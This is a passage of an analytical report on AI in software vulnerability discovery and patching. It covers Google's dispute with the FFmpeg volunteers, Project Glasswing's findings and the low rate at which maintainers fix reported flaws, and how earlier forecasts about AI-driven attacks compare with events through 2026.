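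Another Google vice president, Royal Hansen, was more definite at the December hearing. He said defenders could use the tools that find vulnerabilities to fix them, but only if they adopted AI. Fixing vulnerabilities this way is easier for Google, which decides what patches to accept into its own code, than for people who depend on software that volunteers maintain.

### The dispute with FFmpeg

By autumn 2025, some of those volunteers were openly angry with Google. In *DevSecConflict*, Paxton-Fear (2025) counts 13 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep found in the video library FFmpeg. One was in code that a hobbyist had added for Smush, a video format used in a few 1990s LucasArts games. It was a use-after-free, in which a program frees memory and then writes to it, which can let an attacker run their own code. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the flaw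 affected the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 game.

FFmpeg's developers fixed the flaw but called the report "CVE slop," referring to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Unlike most of the slop that curl had received, the report described a real flaw. The developers asked whether it was fair for "trillion-dollar corporations" to use AI to search "people's hobby code" for flaws and then expect volunteers to fix them. In a post that TechSpot quotes, they said they took security extremely seriously, "but fixes are written by volunteers." Google depends on those volunteers because Chrome and YouTube both use FFmpeg. According to Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google*, the project wanted Google to fund it or stop sending bug reports.

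Google's deadlines made the volunteers angrier. Under a policy it announced in July 2025, Project Zero says publicly within a week that it has reported a vulnerability. It publishes the details after 90 days even if nobody has written a patch.

Before such deadlines became normal, Paxton-Fear explains, companies could leave even critical vulnerabilities unfixed for years, until attackers used them. A deadline puts pressure on the developers, and if they still don't act, users at least find out that they should protect themselves or stop using the product. This works well against a company that has engineers and is neglecting the problem, but much less well against volunteers, because a deadline doesn't give them any more time. Publishing a vulnerability before there is a patch may also be riskier than it used to be if AI can quickly turn public information into a working exploit, as Adkins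 and her co-authors argued in October.

The volunteers' argument that hardly anyone uses the Smush format is weaker. An attacker can choose which file to send, so a format that nobody has watched for decades can still be dangerous if a program will open it. The risk depends on how many installed copies of FFmpeg include the old code and accept files from strangers. Paxton-Fear suggests isolating a rarely used component so that its repair can wait, which is close to the advice Adkins and Evron gave in August to delete unused code. Either step would make the flaw less urgent to patch.

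FFmpeg's developers simply asked that people who report bugs also send patches. Researchers who didn't know how could learn, they said, as the hobbyist who wrote the Smush code had. Some security people replied that their job was to tell people about flaws, and that a project with too many reports should use AI itself. But FFmpeg is among the projects that refuse AI-generated code, according to Paxton-Fear, whose article was sponsored by the security company Semgrep. So Google could not settle the dispute just by attaching a CodeMender patch to every Big Sleep report. Someone at Google would have to write the fix, or FFmpeg would have to change its rules.

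The dispute also strained an older understanding between researchers and developers. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda recalls that when he led the security team for the Go programming language, he told new members that volunteers could ignore most feedback but not vulnerability reports. A researcher who reported a flaw privately, when he could have published it at once, was doing the project a favor, he explained, and the project owed the researcher a prompt response and credit. Valsorda no longer thinks these reports deserve special treatment. The old understanding is harder to keep when one company's AI agent can produce reports faster than a group of volunteers can answer them.

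Google's argument is strongest on disclosure, since keeping quiet about a real flaw doesn't make it safe. But the volunteers are right about the cost. If a company can afford to search FFmpeg with AI and earns money from products that depend on it, it can afford to pay for some of the repairs.

### Schneier's bet on the long term

The October essay on Schneier on Security did not predict which side would come out ahead, and it acknowledged that attacks might not develop as feared. Schneier gave a more definite answer in the December 15 episode of Cloud Security Podcast by Google. Rosenblatt (2026) published an edited transcript in *How AI can boost defenders*.

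Schneier expected an arms race lasting several years. He thought attackers would gain more at first, because the world is full of old, vulnerable code and they can adopt new tools without waiting for purchasing approval. His "long-term bet" was on the defenders, because attackers already work at computer speed, which leaves defenders more room to improve, and because a vulnerability that defenders fix is gone for good. He imagined AI checking code as developers write it, until most new software had almost no bugs.

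This is more optimistic than Adkins's position. His argument holds only if developers don't add flaws faster than AI removes them, and the August warning about insecure code from AI coding assistants is a reason to think they might. A fix is also permanent only on machines that have installed it.

Schneier recognized that automatic repair would be hard to introduce. A company might buy a large piece of software and then want to change it every other day on the advice of its AI, which the vendor wouldn't like. He thought the industry would have to rethink how it sells software and what it means to own it.

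One of the hosts asked whether companies would rather accept break-ins than pay for defense that is fast enough. Schneier said this was an economic problem. Being vulnerable is cheaper for a company only because other people bear much of the cost of a break-in. FFmpeg's dispute with Google was partly about the same problem. Google could pay to find flaws and then benefit from safer software, while volunteers had to fix the flaws in their free time.

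## March to December 2026: her forecasts against events

In March 2026, Adkins and her Google colleague Four Flynn spoke at [un]prompted, a new conference on AI security. Gadi Evron, her co-author on the August warning, opened the conference. According to a summary of the conference, *[un]prompted 2026*, they presented Big Sleep and CodeMender as parts of one effort. Google now had an AI agent for each part of the race Adkins had described, with Big Sleep finding flaws and CodeMender fixing them.

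On April 7, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a program to find flaws in important software with a new AI model. Google joined as a partner, and Adkins supplied its statement. In the version that appeared in The Tribune's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing in alliance with tech giants*, she welcomed the cooperation and said Google would offer the model to participants through its cloud service. She named AI-based attacks among several problems the industry had to work on together, but made no forecast. That month she and Schneier also contributed to a briefing called *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, but it had many contributors, so it is weak evidence of her own views. She has no later known public remarks on the subject, so the forecasts to test are mainly those she made in 2025.

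### Mythos Preview and the head start

The new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of zero-days, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits. The company wanted defenders to be able to search their code before attackers had anything as good.

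By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, including some in power, water and health care. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that the head start might last only until many other AI companies had similar models, which it expected within 6 to 12 months. It warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

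Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He had some support from the March conference, where AISLE, a year-old startup, presented 12 zero-days that its own AI system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. If Schneier is right, the head start was shorter than Anthropic thought, because attackers could already have been using other models to find vulnerabilities.

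A head start helps defenders in the race Adkins described because it delays only the attacker's search. In the earlier worked example where AI sped up only discovery, the attacker had an exploit on day 6 and the exposure lasted 85 days. Suppose attackers get the AI model H days after defenders do. Their exploit is then ready on day 6 + H, and the exposure shrinks to 85 − H days. A head start of 85 days would remove the exposure, and Anthropic's lower estimate of six months would be more than enough.

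That works for one flaw. When the same few people have to fix thousands, most go unpatched for a while, and any still unpatched when attackers get a similar model are exposed. Anthropic had run into this problem by May 22. Its update on the program, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that progress once depended on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, but now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. IST's Philip Reiner had raised almost the same worry with Adkins in December 2024. This bottleneck is the best support events have given her argument that finding flaws is only half the race.

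Google's cloud division was hopeful about the long run but worried about the next few years. Francis deSouza, its chief operating officer, wrote in April that developers would eventually build these abilities into their work and make code harder to exploit than ever. Google Cloud called the time until then "a critical window of risk."

### Did AI break defense within six months?

Adkins and Evron warned that AI could break cyber defense within six months, a period that ended at the end of February 2026. They never defined "break", so the fairest test is whether attackers were by then using AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond.

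Attackers had used AI to help exploit systems before the deadline, notably in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed. But a more direct sign of what Adkins and Evron feared came only in May 2026, when Google's threat analysts (GTIG) reported that criminals had used an AI model to help find a zero-day and turn it into a working exploit. The group planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google told the software's maker, which patched the flaw before the attack could begin. In June, Google's Joyce (2026) told a hearing that this was the only confirmed case the company had seen so far of attackers developing a zero-day exploit with AI.

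The clearest case came after the deadline, and the defenders won. If the warning meant a general collapse, it was too early. There may be more than the one confirmed case, though, because Google can count only what it notices. Joyce thought it reasonable to infer that governments were doing similar work, and Adkins had warned in 2024 that some uses of AI might stay hidden from companies like Google for a while. The Next Web reported that Google did not believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini.

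The flaw also matters for her forecasts. It was a mistake in the program's logic that undermined security but that ordinary scanning tools would treat as correct. Such a mistake need not make a program crash, so a fuzzer may miss it. In August 2025 Adkins had said that AI was only doing what people already knew how to do. A skilled person might have found this flaw too, but the criminals' AI had gone beyond the limits of the standard tools. The Next Web concluded that criminals were finding such flaws with AI "at scale", but one prevented campaign is not enough to show that.

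The August warning was also about speed, and events seem to support that part better. In July, Google's *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026) described the average time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its exploitation as "plummeting." In October, the credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities still typically take three months to patch. If exploits keep arriving sooner while patching takes that long, attackers will exploit more vulnerabilities before defenders patch them, even if no single event looks like a collapse.

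### From chat prompts to autonomous attacks

Adkins's November 2025 forecast was more cautious. She expected attackers to progress gradually toward end-to-end attack tools, and in March 2026 they were still far from having them. Aaron Brown of Amazon's cloud division told the [un]prompted conference that leading models scored 80% on isolated security tasks but 0% on multi-stage operations.

Six months later, on September 8, Google Cloud published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy." Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported that month that attackers had begun giving AI agents operational tasks in multi-stage attacks during 2026. Before that, they had mostly asked chatbots for help with research and troubleshooting. Google Cloud reported that the model now made decisions during the attack, where before it had only given advice. In November,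 GTIG again described a shift to autonomous attacks in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a Google post that also promotes the company's defensive product.

Adkins was right about the direction of change. Her forecast had no dates, so it is hard to say whether the change came faster than she expected, but less than a year is little time for organizations that take three months to install a patch. This is also not necessarily the tool she most feared, because an attacker who hands several stages to an agent may still make the main decisions, as in the espionage campaign.

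She had also told NBC that the danger would come when someone released a free AI hacking tool, and that part of her forecast has held up well. Google Cloud reported that various attackers were using agentic tools such as Strix and HexStrike, which her October essay had already cited. The attackers had not had to build these tools themselves.

It is much harder to establish whether small firms have suffered most. A firm without a security team may never learn whether a person or an AI agent broke in, or even that anyone did. Small firms also rarely hire investigators like Mandiant's, so they tend to be missing from investigators' case files. The reasoning behind her warning is still sound, because attackers who can run many agents cheaply no longer have to save their effort for large targets.

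### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

Far more vulnerabilities became public in 2026 than in any earlier year. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 new entries in the public catalogue by November 9. The French technology site Clubic reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. It also reported that attackers had exploited about 1.4% of the flaws. The two sources probably didn't count exactly the same things.

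The share of vulnerabilities that are exploited has hardly changed, at 1.4%, but the total has doubled, so twice as many have been exploited. For 100,000 flaws, 1.4% is 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 for a total half that size. The share for 2026 will probably rise, since attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws and investigators often discover exploitation late. Many of these flaws had existed for years before anyone looked for them with AI, so the doubled total doesn't mean that software got twice as bad.

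The best public record of what happens after AI finds a flaw comes from Anthropic, which publishes its results for open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on November 2, for flaws found by Mythos Preview and its other Claude models over the previous year:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
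| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Fixed in a new release by maintainers | 629 |

Most candidates never got past the first line, because people have to check them. Anthropic also had many confirmed flaws that it had not reported because it lacked the capacity. Meanwhile, language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

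Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck drew a harsher conclusion from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of 7,349 of the findings. After he removed duplicates and withdrawn entries, 5,276 remained. Only 217 of these had the status "fixed," while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German site that runs its own AI search for vulnerabilities, explained that Anthropic's higher count of 629 fixes includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and by Garrity's, about 4%.

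Both percentages partly reflect delays in reporting. Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's entries after early September, which gave many maintainers less than two months to respond. It also updates the ledger in occasional batches. Some of the 1,654 duplicates may be flaws that somebody else reported and developers have already fixed. Even so, the ledger gained only 15 fixes in those two months. If maintainers produced all 629 fixes in the seven months after Glasswing began, they averaged about 90 a month. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 reports would take another four years, far longer than the head start Anthropic expected.

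Not every report needs a fix. Curl's Daniel Stenberg received 45 from Anthropic. Of the first 34 that the project published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were awaiting a decision. Outside firms confirmed a much higher share, 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. However, they counted a bug as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers would never fix it, and they had not reviewed most of the reports that Anthropic sent out. Curl still had a better experience with these reports than with the "slop" of 2025. But checking a plausible report takes time even when it turns out to be wrong, and in October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because so many were arriving.

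KIberblick suggests that fewer, better reports would help. It had checked and reported 120 findings to 15 projects, with evidence developers could reproduce, and the projects had fixed 80% of them. The sample is small and the organization is judging its own work, but the result fits Adkins's argument. Using AI to find flaws faster delays repairs if the reports arrive faster than people can check them.

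Anthropic's ledger leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, which is an important part of Glasswing. Those repairs may go much better, since the companies control the code. In late November, Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That number isn't directly comparable with the 629, because an "issue" can be much smaller than a vulnerability in FFmpeg or Linux. Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for the most serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027. If volunteers were already struggling with Google's 90 days, the shorter period will make the problem worse unless more reports come with a usable patch.

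Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities he could attribute to Anthropic. He took this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could also mean that Glasswing was working, since defenders may have fixed flaws before attackers could use them. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, the expected number is about six, and the difference between six and two is too small to support either reading. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, which may partly explain its report's sharp tone, but its figures for the ledger match Anthropic's.

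### Google's account of its own defense

Google's *Combating AI-driven threats* describes how a company with vast resources tries to keep up. Google starts with a central inventory of its software, including the outside components each product depends on. AI models scan the code before release, and Google ranks the flaws by how easily an attacker could reach them and how much damage they could do. Cheaper models do most of the scanning, while the most capable ones work on the riskiest software. Google repeats the same scans because a model may find a flaw on its second attempt that it missed on its first.

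Several models then propose patches, which other software agents test. Automated patching runs around the clock, and the system detects and reverses any patch that disrupts a service. Engineers also delete unused code and rewrite some old components in programming languages that prevent memory errors. Google is doing much of what Adkins has recommended since 2024.

Google's account does not settle the debate Adkins had described over human review of AI-written patches. Google describes agents working independently under high-level human supervision in one place and promises "human review" in another, and these could be very different arrangements.

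The larger problem is that Google reports no results, such as how many flaws it fixed, how long the repairs took, how often patches failed or whether successful attacks became rarer. The paper is useful as a description of a method, but it can't show that the method has put Google ahead of attackers. It also ends by advertising Google AI Threat Defense, a product that Google Cloud says is based on the company's own approach.

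A smaller software company could copy some of this by listing the components it uses, deleting old code, scanning new code before release and using a cheap model for most of the work. It would have more trouble staffing a team that can undo a bad patch at any hour, and unlike Google, it couldn't make a large supplier prove that its products are secure.

Most of the paper is irrelevant to a dental practice, which writes no software and usually can't see or change the code it depends on. Google wants to sell protection to organizations of all sizes, but the practice would probably benefit more from the advice Adkins gave in 2024, which was to use software that updates itself and let it install the updates.
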